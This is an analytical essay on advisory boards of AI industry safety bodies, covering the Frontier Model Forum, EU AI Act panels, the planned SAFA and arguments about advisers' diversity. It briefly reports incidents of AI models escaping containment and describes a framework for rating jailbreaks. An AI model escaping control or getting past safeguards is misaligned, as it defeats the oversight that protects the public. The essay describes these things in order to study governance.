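# Advisory boards of AI industry safety bodies and their influence on priorities

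## What an advisory board is and whom it advises

An advisory board is a standing group of outsiders who give an organisation advice that it is free to reject. Some organisations call theirs a council, a committee or a panel, but the name does not show what powers the board has. AI companies have promised such boards when founding industry safety bodies, which are organisations that competing companies set up and fund to work together on the safety of their products.

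The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit founded in 2023, is one such body. Its *Our mission* lists three tasks: to identify good practice and support the writing of standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help share information among companies, governments, academics and civil society (non-governmental organisations, campaign groups and community groups). The Forum works mainly on large risks to the public, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Its member firms fund it through fees. Its *Membership* listed six firms in mid-2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

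OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with other large AI companies to create a standards body. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), it is modelled on the American self-regulator for brokers and investment firms. Unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* said the three companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

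An industry safety body usually has an operating board, which runs it and makes its binding decisions. Staff of the member companies fill most or all of the seats. At the Frontier Model Forum, an executive director leads the work and a board of member firms' representatives oversees it. An advisory board is separate from the operating board and makes no decisions. GIFCT, a counter-terrorism forum whose founders include Meta and Microsoft, has both kinds of board (GIFCT, *Governance*). The Frontier Model Forum's founders promised an advisory board in its *Our purpose*.

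Before advice to an industry safety body can change a product, the advisers must persuade the operating board, whose members must then persuade the companies that employ them. Advisers to a single company skip one of these steps. Advisers to a regulator are in a different position because the regulator can compel companies to act.

### How much power outsiders can have

Formal arrangements for outside advice differ in what the advised body owes its advisers. Most fall into one of four levels of obligation: consultation on request, a standing board with no right to an answer, a board whose advice must receive a response, and seats with votes. The European Union has examples of two of these levels. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced that on 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed two advisory bodies under the AI Act, the Union's law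 on artificial intelligence: a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and an Advisory Forum with members from academia, civil society and industry.

Consultation on request gives outsiders the least influence. The organisation decides whom to ask, when, and about what, and it can stop asking. The founders of the Frontier Model Forum offered this in 2023, saying they planned to consult civil society and governments over the following weeks. Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparity*, which thirty organisations sent in April 2026 to the head of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, describes the problems with relying on such consultation. Because the Advisory Forum did not yet exist, the letter says, a group needed established networks, institutional knowledge and closeness to Brussels to contribute effectively.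 The organisations welcomed occasional consultations but wanted something predictable, partly because groups with uncertain funding have to plan their staff time.

The AI Act's Advisory Forum is a standing board. The European Commission's *Article 67* provides for at least two meetings a year, co-chairs elected by the members, and a public annual report. The Forum may prepare opinions at the request of the Commission or of the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission must consult the Forum, among others, when it prepares requests for technical standards and when it drafts common specifications, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* explains. But nothing in the article obliges the Commission or the AI Board to reply to the Forum's advice. The Commission also has a large say in the agenda. At the Forum's meeting in November 2026, according to the European Commission's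 *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, the AI Office presented the topics on which it wanted advice, and members chose between discussing AI companions and AI agents.

An advised body with a duty to respond must answer recommendations and give reasons when it refuses them. The AI Office has something close to this duty towards the Scientific Panel, but only when the panel requests documents that an AI company holds. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a panel member who needs such documents for a task to get the backing of a third of the panel (20 experts, if all 60 seats are full) and to show why the task is impossible without them. The AI Office must process the request within two weeks of receiving it in complete form. If it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate, it must tell the panel why.

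The same regulation has a weaker rule for what looks like the panel's most serious instrument, the "qualified alert" about a possible systemic risk from a general-purpose model. An alert needs a simple majority of the members and must include reasons. The AI Office has to evaluate it, again within two weeks, and decide whether to act. If the Office decides not to act, it closes the alert, and the regulation does not require it to explain why. So a board can be entitled to reasons on one matter but not on another, and a label such as "independent panel" is a poor guide to when it is entitled to them.

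Outsiders who hold voting seats go beyond advising and take part in decisions. In a multi-stakeholder body, companies and outside groups share formal seats and votes. The example from AI is the Partnership on AI, which the Frontier Model Forum's founders counted among multi-stakeholder efforts. Outsiders' influence in a vote depends on how many seats they hold. On a nine-seat board that decides by simple majority, four outside members who agree need one company member to join them, while a lone outside member needs four.

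These steps rank only formal power. An expert whom a chief executive occasionally calls may have more influence than a board whose reports nobody reads, and someone who never sees the relevant documents can do little with a vote.

### What members know and whom they speak for

Founders who promise a board of varied backgrounds may mean diversity of expertise or diversity of representation. Diversity of expertise is variety in what members know, such as biology, law, computer security or psychology. Diversity of representation is variety in whose interests and experience members speak for. If a virologist is on the board to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, another competent virologist would do about as well. A delegate from a disability organisation brings a mandate, which her successor should also carry even if he knows quite different things.

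Governments have had to write this distinction into rules because it determines who counts as having a conflict of interest. Under the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 30.5.2016* (2016), which sets general rules for the Commission's expert groups, Type A members sit in a personal capacity and must act independently and in the public interest. Type B members represent an interest shared by several stakeholders. Type C members are organisations, whether companies, trade unions, universities or campaign groups. Applicants for Type A seats must declare any interests that bear on the work. If officials find a conflict, they can reject the applicant, restrict what the applicant takes part in, or, after consulting the stakeholders concerned, move the applicant to a Type B seat.

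American practice is similar. When Marilyn Glynn, then general counsel of the Office of Government Ethics, wrote to federal ethics officials in *Federal Advisory Committee Appointments* (2005), the government had more than 960 advisory committees with some 62,000 members. Glynn explained that some members serve as temporary government employees and owe the government their own best judgment. Others are representatives, who voice the views of a group with a stake in the matter, and applying the conflict-of-interest laws to them would defeat the purpose of having them. She warned agencies never to label members representatives to get around the ethics rules. She also warned against reading too much into the word "represent" in a committee's founding law, because a law that calls for a representative of the natural sciences may only require a scientist. Company documents call for the same caution.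 The Frontier Model Forum's founders spoke of "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", which could equally describe a board of specialists or a board of delegates.

The two European bodies show how differently the two aims work in practice. The Scientific Panel exists to provide expertise. The European Commission says it capped the panel at 60 members so that it could function while still "ensuring diversity of expertise". The Commission's call for applicants required a doctorate or equivalent experience. According to the Commission, most members work in academia, and their fields include testing what models can do, cyber offence and measuring computing power. Members may not be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They may not take instructions from anyone, according to the text of *Article 68* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.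 Members do not represent their countries, but the selection rules also provide for one to three nationals of each participating European country, if enough suitable people apply, and for gender balance as far as possible.

The Advisory Forum exists largely to represent different interests, although its members also need recognised expertise in AI. The European Commission says it chose the 174 members from more than 700 applications. The law requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu*, an article on the Czech news site Lupa.cz, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as members, all companies that the panel's rules would exclude. Lukáš Benzl, who chairs the Czech Association of Artificial Intelligence, wrote on LinkedIn that he would represent the association's members. In November 2026 the Forum elected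 a lawyer from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe as co-chair for non-commercial views and an executive of a Portuguese analytics company as co-chair for commercial views.

Judging such boards requires different tests. Other specialists can check an expert's claim about cyber risk, but it is up to disabled users to judge whether a delegate has conveyed what they want.

Both European bodies advise a regulator, not companies, which limits what we can learn from them about industry boards. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* records that, after a special meeting in October 2026 on incidents in which AI models had escaped control, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Those questions had a public authority behind them. Advisers to an industry safety body have no such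 backing, and they advise people who work for the firms whose conduct is at issue. The European bodies also exist because a law requires them. Even so, the Commission closed applications for the Forum in September 2025 and did not name the members until the following June. By then, the civil society groups complained, important decisions on applying the law were already under way or complete. No law requires an operating board to follow through after announcing an advisory board. Company boards can use the European bodies' rules as a model, but those bodies' effects on AI companies, whatever they turn out to be, are not evidence of how a board set up by the companies themselves would affect them.

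### Adoption and influence

An advised body adopts a recommendation when it does what its advisers recommended, for whatever reason. The advisers have influence when their advice changes what the body does. An invented case shows why adoption does not prove influence, though people easily assume it does.

Suppose an AI company tests each new model for four weeks before release. In January its managers privately decide to raise this to eight weeks. In March the company's advisory board, unaware of the decision, recommends eight weeks, and in April the company announces that it accepts the recommendation in full. A company adopts advice when it does what the board recommended, but the board has influence only if the company acts differently than it would have without the advice. In this case the company adopted the recommendation, but the board had no influence because the company would have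 moved to eight weeks anyway.

The reverse can also happen. A board might ask for twelve weeks of testing when the managers plan no change, and the company might refuse but quietly move from four weeks to six. A count of accepted recommendations would give this board a zero, although it was the only one of the two boards that affected testing.

Nobody observes *Y*₀, the outcome without the advice. For example, the AI Office adopted the Scientific Panel's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, which covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed afterwards. Officials investigating such incidents might well have asked much the same questions without the panel, and the published account does not show whether they would have.

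Several kinds of evidence bear on advisory boards in AI, and some come closer to *Y*₀ than others. Founding documents can show what the founders promised and which powers they granted, and later documents from the same body can show whether they kept to it. Theory can identify the conditions under which varied outsiders would improve a decision, or under which a company would do better for itself by ignoring them, but not how often those conditions hold. Experiments come closest to observing influence because a researcher can give advice to some people and withhold it from others, but the participants have no product to release and no investors to answer to. Where a board publishes its recommendations and the advised body publishes its replies, a reader can measure adoption and examine the reasons for refusals. Case reports on single companies can sometimes show whether a decision came before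 or after the advice, which would have been enough to rule out influence in the invented example. Statistical studies can give rates of adoption across many boards and years, though mostly for governments and other industries, where the advised body may have different reasons to follow advice.

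## The Frontier Model Forum's promised board in its own documents

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, according to *Publications*, the Forum's list of papers and news. In the launch text, the four companies said that the Forum would establish an advisory board "over the coming months" to help guide its "strategy and priorities". They also promised a charter, funding, and a working group and executive board to lead the work. A board of company representatives now runs the Forum, so the founders kept their promise of an executive board.

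The companies repeated the promise of an advisory board on 25 October 2023, when they named Chris Meserole, who had directed an AI initiative at the Brookings Institution, as the Forum's first executive director. Three months after the first promise, the board was again due "over the coming months". This time the companies said it would represent "a range of perspectives and expertise".

By September 2024, the Frontier Model Forum no longer gave a date for its promised global advisory board. Its website said that the board "will" inform the Forum's work and that the members would be leaders from across the AI field, including academia and civil society. This described the membership more specifically than either 2023 announcement but gave the board a smaller role, informing the Forum's work rather than guiding its strategy. The wording did not make clear whether the board already existed.

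Two years later, in September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's website no longer included the sentence about advisers. It still described the executive director and the operating board in almost the same words, but its description of the Forum's governance ended there. The Forum probably removed the line about advisers on purpose, since it kept the neighbouring sentence, but it may only have been deleting a reference to a plan it had given up long before.

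The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* makes no mention of an advisory board either. It lists six members of the operating board, and all six work for member firms:

- Nicole Foster, a director for AI and machine learning at Amazon Web Services
- Michael Sellitto, head of global affairs at Anthropic
- Owen Larter, head of frontier policy and public affairs at Google DeepMind
- Polina Zvyagina, director of AI policy and governance at Meta
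- Natasha Crampton, chief responsible AI officer at Microsoft
- Sasha Baker, head of national security policy at OpenAI

Most of these are policy jobs, so several of the people who decide the Forum's priorities work to represent their companies to governments and the public. That may help them carry a decision back to their employers, but it does not make them a substitute for outsiders.

No announcement of an appointment to the advisory board has been found, nor any explanation of why the plan lapsed. None of the titles on the Frontier Model Forum's list, which covers July 2023 to July 2026, refers to an advisory board. This doesn't prove that the board never existed, because an item with a general title, such as the August 2024 progress update, could mention one, and the Forum could have taken on advisers without announcing it. The Forum may also have dropped the idea, postponed it, or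 decided that its expert groups already did the job.

### What the Forum chose to work on

The founders wanted advice on priorities, but the Forum has since set them without any visible advisory board. In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum described its focus as risks to public safety and critical infrastructure. Its 2026 description refers to "significant risks to public safety and security", such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyber threats, and no longer mentions critical infrastructure by name. The Forum has also added "security" to "safety" in each of its three mandates and removed "independent research" from one, which now refers only to advancing the science. By September 2024 it had dropped a fourth aim from October 2023, to support the use of AI against society's biggest problems.

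This change is smaller than it may seem, because biological weapons and cyberattacks were always threats to public safety, and the word "including" in the newer text leaves room for other risks. The Forum's choice of work is better evidence of its priorities, and the annual report lists four workstreams. AI-Bio deals with models that could help someone cause biological harm. AI-Cyber covers the use of models to attack and defend computer systems, while AI Security covers protecting the models themselves from theft and tampering. Frontier AI Frameworks helps companies write and apply their policies for managing the most severe risks, including the thresholds at which they take extra precautions.

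The publications fit this pattern. By the end of July 2026 the Forum had listed 18 issue briefs, five technical reports and one research update, on subjects such as biosafety thresholds, security practices for AI agents and nuclear security. None of the titles refers to employment, discrimination, privacy or the environment. A July 2026 brief covers testing in several languages, which a delegate from a non-English-speaking country might well have asked for, but it too is about biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks.

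It is unclear whether outside members would have added anything. Some of the same companies have supported a much wider list of concerns when someone else convened them. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports ten principles that the king presented in December 2026, developed with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Nvidia and others. They call for AI to serve people and the environment, for its benefits and burdens to be shared fairly, and for more opportunities for fulfilling work and education. However, it is easy for a company to support a principle, and the initiative does not commit anyone to a research programme. It shows that these firms are willing to discuss such matters, but not that they would have let advisers put them on the Forum's agenda.

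Outsiders could also have contested decisions inside the existing workstreams. In March 2025 the Forum published a three-tier scheme for sharing the results of biological safety tests: some for the public, some for trusted expert networks only, and some for the company alone. The Forum says the scheme reflects preliminary thinking across its member firms. Companies have an interest in how results are assigned to these tiers, and a campaigner for transparency might have assigned them differently. The same month, the member firms signed an agreement to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum says it wants to develop the arrangement to support wider collaboration, and an advisory board might have pressed it to do so sooner.

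The Frontier Model Forum's documents do not show what the promised advisory board would have recommended, which depends on whom the companies would have picked. A board of virologists and security researchers might have urged the Forum to narrow its focus further. The documents also do not show how the operating board would have responded to a request for work on, say, employment.

There is a good case for a narrow technical mandate. The Forum is small, with operating revenue of $3 million in fiscal 2025, and it could easily take on more than it can handle. Its members know things about dangerous capabilities that few others know, and some of that knowledge is unsafe to publish. One group funded through the Forum's research programme was still waiting for a review of the hazards of publication before releasing its test questions on bacterial weapons. Other organisations can take up other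 problems, and the founders said in 2023 that they would support the Partnership on AI and similar efforts.

This is a strong argument against turning the Forum into a representative body for all AI issues, but a weaker one against an advisory board, whose members need not be generalists. Independent biosecurity specialists could work within the narrow mandate and still disagree with the companies about how dangerous a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards. The founders had said they wanted advice on priorities, and choosing which severe risks to work on first is a question of priorities.

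### Other routes for outside input

The Forum does hear from outsiders through its biosafety working group, which met "bi-monthly" with experts from inside and outside the member firms to discuss threats, tests, thresholds and safeguards. According to the annual report, the meetings helped inform three issue briefs, including the one on disclosure tiers. The group may be the closest thing in practice to the promised board, at least in expertise. However, the experts worked on the content of papers in a field the Forum had already chosen, and the annual report does not name them or identify any passage their advice changed.

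The AI Safety Fund supports outside research. The Forum's four founding companies and several philanthropic donors set it up in late 2023, and it has grown to $12 million. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in its second, in November 2025. One grantee, SecureBio, produced the Virology Capabilities Test, which uses 322 questions, some with micrographs and photographs, to measure how well a model can help with practical virology problems. Company safety teams and regulators can use the test. A good test can matter more than written recommendations because its results are hard for a company to dismiss.

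Still, grantees can influence the Fund's choice of subjects only by proposing projects that its managers like. Control of the Fund has also moved closer to the companies. The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, ran it at first, and the founders planned to give the institute an advisory committee of independent experts, company experts and people with experience of grant-making. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum took over the Fund. It plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped" projects aimed at urgent obstacles in safety and security research. The annual report does not say whether the committee still exists.

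The most open route is public comment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, online by late November 2026, presents a method for rating jailbreaks, which are reproducible techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Assessors score a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The combined scores determine its tier, so companies can deal with the worst cases first.

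Anyone may send comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum says it will review them "in consultation with our members" and incorporate relevant input into a new version. It has not promised to publish the comments or explain why it rejects any, so this is only consultation on request. Comments also come late in the process. The announcement quotes executives from five member companies, one of whom credits the Forum's staff and security experts across those companies with putting the framework together. Commenters can propose changes to the scoring, but they have no obvious place to argue that the Forum should have spent the year on another problem.

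### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Most of what is known about it comes from a 24 September 2026 report in The Information. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which relays that report, SAFA would write guidelines for reporting incidents, set qualifications for auditors, work out what the companies' voluntary safety commitments mean in practice, and support outside organisations that test models before release. The planners disagreed about whether SAFA should also test models itself.

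SAFA could thus have more direct effects on companies than the Forum, which mainly publishes guidance and arranges cooperation. However, Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers. The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

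Outsiders may get a larger role in SAFA than they have at the Forum. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body in July 2026. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a board on which independent technical experts would hold a majority, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. With that majority, outsiders would control the operating board instead of having to persuade it. It is unclear whether the plan for SAFA still includes this majority.

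Most of the rumoured candidates are former officials or technical specialists. The planners reportedly considered Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, White House advisers under Trump and Biden respectively, for chief executive. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says the companies had already approached both. Former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg were on a shortlist for chair. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs the AI evaluation non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's AI testing centre. Christiano had also recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, so it is debatable whether he would count as an outsider. None of the six obviously represents people affected by AI, such as workers or patients, although rumoured candidates are weak evidence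 of the final membership.

By 4 December 2026 no news had emerged of a launch, a board or an appointment. Meanwhile, the companies had moved towards asking for legislation. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that Congress require independent audits and evaluators stationed inside AI companies, arguing that only a law could make every company comply. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat, so a voluntary body would have to persuade him or work without him.

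### The White House accord

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) explains that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities are the title and subtitle of one document. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* does not list Amazon or Microsoft, both members of the Forum, among the signatories.

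Each signatory agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of its models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of its board of directors. None of these is an advisory board. The external auditor's task is to assess whether controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An auditor can therefore find that a company's test for biological risks does not work, but has no mandate to say that the company should be testing for something else.

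The directors' committee has more authority, since it receives the auditors' reports and must ensure that the company fixes the problems they identify. It too supervises existing controls. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Outside advice on priorities might have been most useful at those meetings, but the published accounts of the accord mention no seat for advisers. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no formal enforcement mechanism.

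### What founding documents can prove

The Forum's documents show that its four founders promised an advisory board twice in 2023, and that the Forum removed its reference to one sometime between September 2024 and September 2026. They don't establish the founders' motives. The documents would be the same whether the founders were ethics washing, meaning using apparent oversight to win trust without changing conduct, or sincerely wanted advisers but never appointed them. Internal correspondence could settle the point, but none is public.

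One problem is that the promise was too vague to check. The founders gave no deadline more specific than the coming months, and they did not say how many seats the advisory board would have, how its members would be appointed, or whether the operating board would have to respond to its advice. GIFCT, by contrast, has published terms of reference for its advisory committee. If SAFA's founders publish a charter with those details, outsiders will at least be able to tell whether the companies have kept their word.

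## Why varied backgrounds should matter, and why advice may be ignored

The founders of the Frontier Model Forum promised advisers with "a range of perspectives and expertise", but they did not explain how that range would improve the Forum's priorities. Outsiders might improve them by bringing new information, weighing harms differently, challenging assumptions that insiders share, or making decisions more legitimate to the public.

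### Four routes from diversity to priorities

The simplest argument for including outsiders is that they know things company staff do not. An engineer at a small water utility may know that many utilities run control software too old to repair, so that even a modest gain in an AI model's hacking skills would be dangerous. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) argues that AI companies are often detached from the people their systems affect most, and that diverse members make it more likely that someone will spot an unprecedented risk. The engineer's knowledge helps only if she shares it and the staff believe her. Experiments on pooling information test how often people in groups share what they know.

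Outsiders may also disagree with companies about which harms matter most. Suppose everyone accepts that a new model slightly raises the chance of a deadly epidemic and will probably put 50,000 call-centre workers out of work. They could still disagree about how much of a safety budget each problem deserves. AI companies' staff have no special authority on that question and will bear few of the harms themselves, which is the best argument for giving seats to people who will. But these members can change priorities only if the company treats the choice as open. If the charter limits the body to catastrophic risks, for example, its chair can rule a trade unionist's arguments about job losses out of order.

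People in one industry also tend to read the same papers and profit from the same beliefs. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, warn that leaders who rely too heavily on like-minded advisers risk groupthink. Staff at every member firm might assume, for example, that a dangerous ability will show up in tests before release. An outsider with no stake in that assumption can ask what supports it. But she must hear about a company's plans while the company can still change them, and be willing to annoy the people who invited her.

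Finally, a varied board may make people more willing to accept a company's decisions, including those the board did not change. This depends on what the public thinks of the board, so announcing one is not enough. Google shut down an advisory council in 2019, a week after announcing it, following protests over its choice of members. There is also a moral argument that people whom a decision could seriously harm have a claim to be heard, whether or not they improve the decision.

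A board of virologists might supply excellent information but very little legitimacy. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* points out that different concepts of diversity often come with different reasons for valuing it, and that people who overlook this can draw unjustified conclusions. This is a danger with the two best-known mathematical arguments for diversity, which concern estimating facts and solving problems.

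### Averaging estimates of a fact

Page, in *Making the Difference*, argues that people with diverse tools can outperform people of higher ability at both prediction and problem-solving. Page's diversity prediction theorem supports the first half of this claim. When several people estimate the same quantity, the squared error of their average equals their average squared individual error minus the variance of their estimates:

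(*c* − *θ*)² = average of (*s* − *θ*)² − average of (*s* − *c*)²

Here *θ* is the true value, *s* is one person's estimate and *c* is the average of all the estimates. The result follows from writing each person's error, *s* − *θ*, as (*s* − *c*) + (*c* − *θ*), then squaring it and averaging over everyone. The cross term disappears because the estimates' differences from their average add up to zero.

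Suppose three advisers estimate how many of 100 biology students could complete a difficult laboratory procedure with an AI model's help, and the true number is 50. The table gives the results for three possible sets of estimates.

| Estimates | Average estimate | Average squared individual error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 70 | 40 | 566.7 | 466.7 | 100 |
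| 25, 30, 35 | 30 | 416.7 | 16.7 | 400 |
| 5, 30, 55 | 30 | 816.7 | 416.7 | 400 |

If the correct answer is 50, advisers who answer 20, 30 and 70 are individually less accurate, on average, than advisers who answer 25, 30 and 35. But the first group's high guess partly cancels its low ones, so its average is off by 10, while the second group's is off by 20.

Variety alone does not produce this benefit. Spreading the estimates from 25, 30 and 35 to 5, 30 and 55 adds 400 to the variance, but it also adds 400 to the average individual error, so the group is no closer to the truth. In *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Romaniega (2023) stresses that ability and diversity play asymmetric roles in the theorem. If every adviser is exactly right, the average must be right, but no amount of variance guarantees a good average.

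The theorem holds for any set of numbers, so it is not evidence that real boards estimate well. It also assumes that someone averages the estimates. If the most confident member wins the argument, or the company picks the estimate it likes best, the group may do no better than one person.

More importantly for priorities, the theorem applies only when there is a true value to estimate. A virologist might want 10% of a safety budget to go to research on employment, while a trade unionist wants 70%. Their average, 40%, may be a reasonable compromise, but it is not more accurate than either figure because there is no correct percentage.

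### Searching for a better solution

The other mathematical argument for diversity concerns teams searching for the best solution to a problem. Hong and Page (2004) reported in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* that a team picked at random from a diverse population of problem solvers did better than a team of the best individual performers.

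*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) repeats the simulation behind this result. Each problem is a ring of 2,000 possible answers with random scores from 1 to 100. A simulated problem solver has three step sizes between 1 and 12, say 3, 7 and 12. It checks whether the answer three places ahead scores higher and moves there if so. Then it tries seven places and twelve, and repeats the cycle until no step helps. In a team, each member starts where the previous one got stuck, and the search ends when nobody can find an improvement. Teams of nine randomly chosen solvers averaged 94.82, against 92.53 for teams of the nine best individuals, and scored higher in 97.6% of 1,000 runs.

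The best individuals did worse together because they were too alike. On one of the rings, all nine used steps of both 4 and 12, so when one got stuck, the others had few different steps to try.

Hong and Page also offered a theorem to explain the simulation. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem was trivial once corrected. Her example uses six kinds of problem solver, with unlimited copies of each. A random draw of 50 will almost certainly include all six kinds, while the best 50 from a random draw of 10,000 will almost certainly all be copies of the single best kind. The theorem's assumptions guarantee that all six kinds together always find the best answer and that copies of one kind sometimes fail, so the random 50 must do better. Page had suggested that employers keep the theorem in mind when choosing 200 people from thousands,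 but Thompson pointed out that job applicants do not come in identical copies.

She also objected to the simulation. Computer scientists have long known that randomness can improve algorithms, and she thought this explained the random teams' success. To check, she built teams with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity, and they did worse than the median random team.

Grim and colleagues replied that the measure was poor. It compares step sizes position by position, so a solver with steps 1, 2 and 3 counts as completely different from one with steps 3, 1 and 2, although both use the same steps. Grim and colleagues also built teams, without random choice, to cover as many different step sizes as possible, and these teams beat the random ones. Singer also defends diversity as the explanation in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*. Kuehn goes further in *Diversity,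 Ability, and Democracy* (2017), calling Thompson's mathematical criticisms of the theorem incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, though he values her discussion of randomisation. I think Thompson is right that the theorem contains little beyond its assumptions, but her objection does not undermine the simulation.

But the simulation does not show that diverse groups generally beat experts. When scores are purely random, doing well on one problem does not predict success on the next. Grim and colleagues therefore made the rings smoother, so that neighbouring answers had similar scores. Skill then carried over between problems, as real expertise does, and beyond a fairly low level of smoothness the teams of top performers won. Their lead was small, for example 0.760 to 0.756 on a scale from 0 to 1. When solvers could choose from a wider range of step sizes, the random teams moved ahead again.

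The best way to choose advisers on AI safety priorities may depend on whether past success at the task predicts future success. People who are good at finding security holes in one program are usually good at finding them in the next, so a board that advises on security testing should probably consist of the best specialists available. But nobody has a long record of predicting which new AI capability will do harm first, so there is less reason to trust a ranking of candidates for that task and more reason to choose people who use different methods.

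*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (Reijula and Kuorikoski, 2022) concludes from its own replication that these models cannot reliably show whether or when diversity beats ability. *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?* (Barrett, 2025) argues that critics have been too quick to dismiss the theorem's relevance to real democracies. But two of the theorem's assumptions make it hard to apply to advisory boards.

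The result assumes that everyone ranks the possible answers in the same way, which Romaniega lists first among its assumptions. Board members who disagree about which harms matter do not share a ranking, and one member's improvement may look to another like a step backwards. The result therefore supports diversity of expertise but not diversity of representation. The University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, a news item on the original research, explained that "diversity" meant differences in how people approach problems, not necessarily in race, gender, age or life experience.

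Weymark shows in *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* that the theorem also cannot apply to a choice between two options. Suppose a company must either release a model or hold it back, and holding it back is better. The theorem assumes that for every wrong answer, somebody in the group can improve on it, so at least one member would move from "release" to "hold back". It also assumes that nobody ever moves to a worse answer. That member would therefore reach the right answer from either starting point, which contradicts the theorem's assumption that every member sometimes fails.

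### When advisers and companies want different things

These arguments for diversity assume that members honestly report what they know and that others believe them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses what happens when a better-informed sender advises a receiver who wants something different, and the receiver then takes an action that affects both. In equilibrium, where each correctly anticipates the other's strategy, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies. Under further assumptions, the receiver does better when the two have more similar preferences. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

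Suppose an adviser knows how dangerous a model is on a scale from 0 to 100, while the company knows only that every value is equally likely. The company wants a level of precaution equal to the danger, but the adviser wants 10 points more. If the company believed the adviser's exact figures, the adviser would report 60 when the danger was 50, so the company cannot rely on them.

The adviser can still credibly report whether the danger is above or below 30. The company responds with precautions at the middle of the reported range, which is 15 for "below 30" and 65 for "above 30". At a danger of exactly 30, the adviser would like precautions of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. When the danger is lower than 30 he prefers 15, and when it is higher he prefers 65, so he has no reason to lie. If he wanted 25 points more precaution than the company, even this rough report would not be credible,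 and the company would learn nothing from him.

When a campaigner wants much more caution than the company does, the company expects her to raise the alarm and discounts her warnings even when she is right. Migrow and colleagues found that adding advisers can make this worse. In their model, an adviser tells the truth only if a lie would move the decision by more than twice the gap between what he and the leader want. Suppose he wants 10 points more precaution than the leader. If a false alarm would add 30 points, it would overshoot his goal by 20, so he does better by telling the truth and ending up 10 points short. On a board with other informed members, a false alarm might add only 12 points, which would overshoot his goal by just 2 and give him a reason to exaggerate.

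Advisers can avoid the discount if the company can check what they tell it. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes models like Sobel and Crawford's from models in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. A test that anyone can rerun, such as the virology test that the Frontier Model Forum's fund supported, moves advisers closer to the second case. Migrow and colleagues cite work by Che and Kartik showing that an adviser whose initial beliefs differ from the leader's may work harder to find and disclose verifiable evidence. An outsider who thinks the company is wrong therefore has a good reason to look for proof.

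### Why a company may prefer advisers who agree with it

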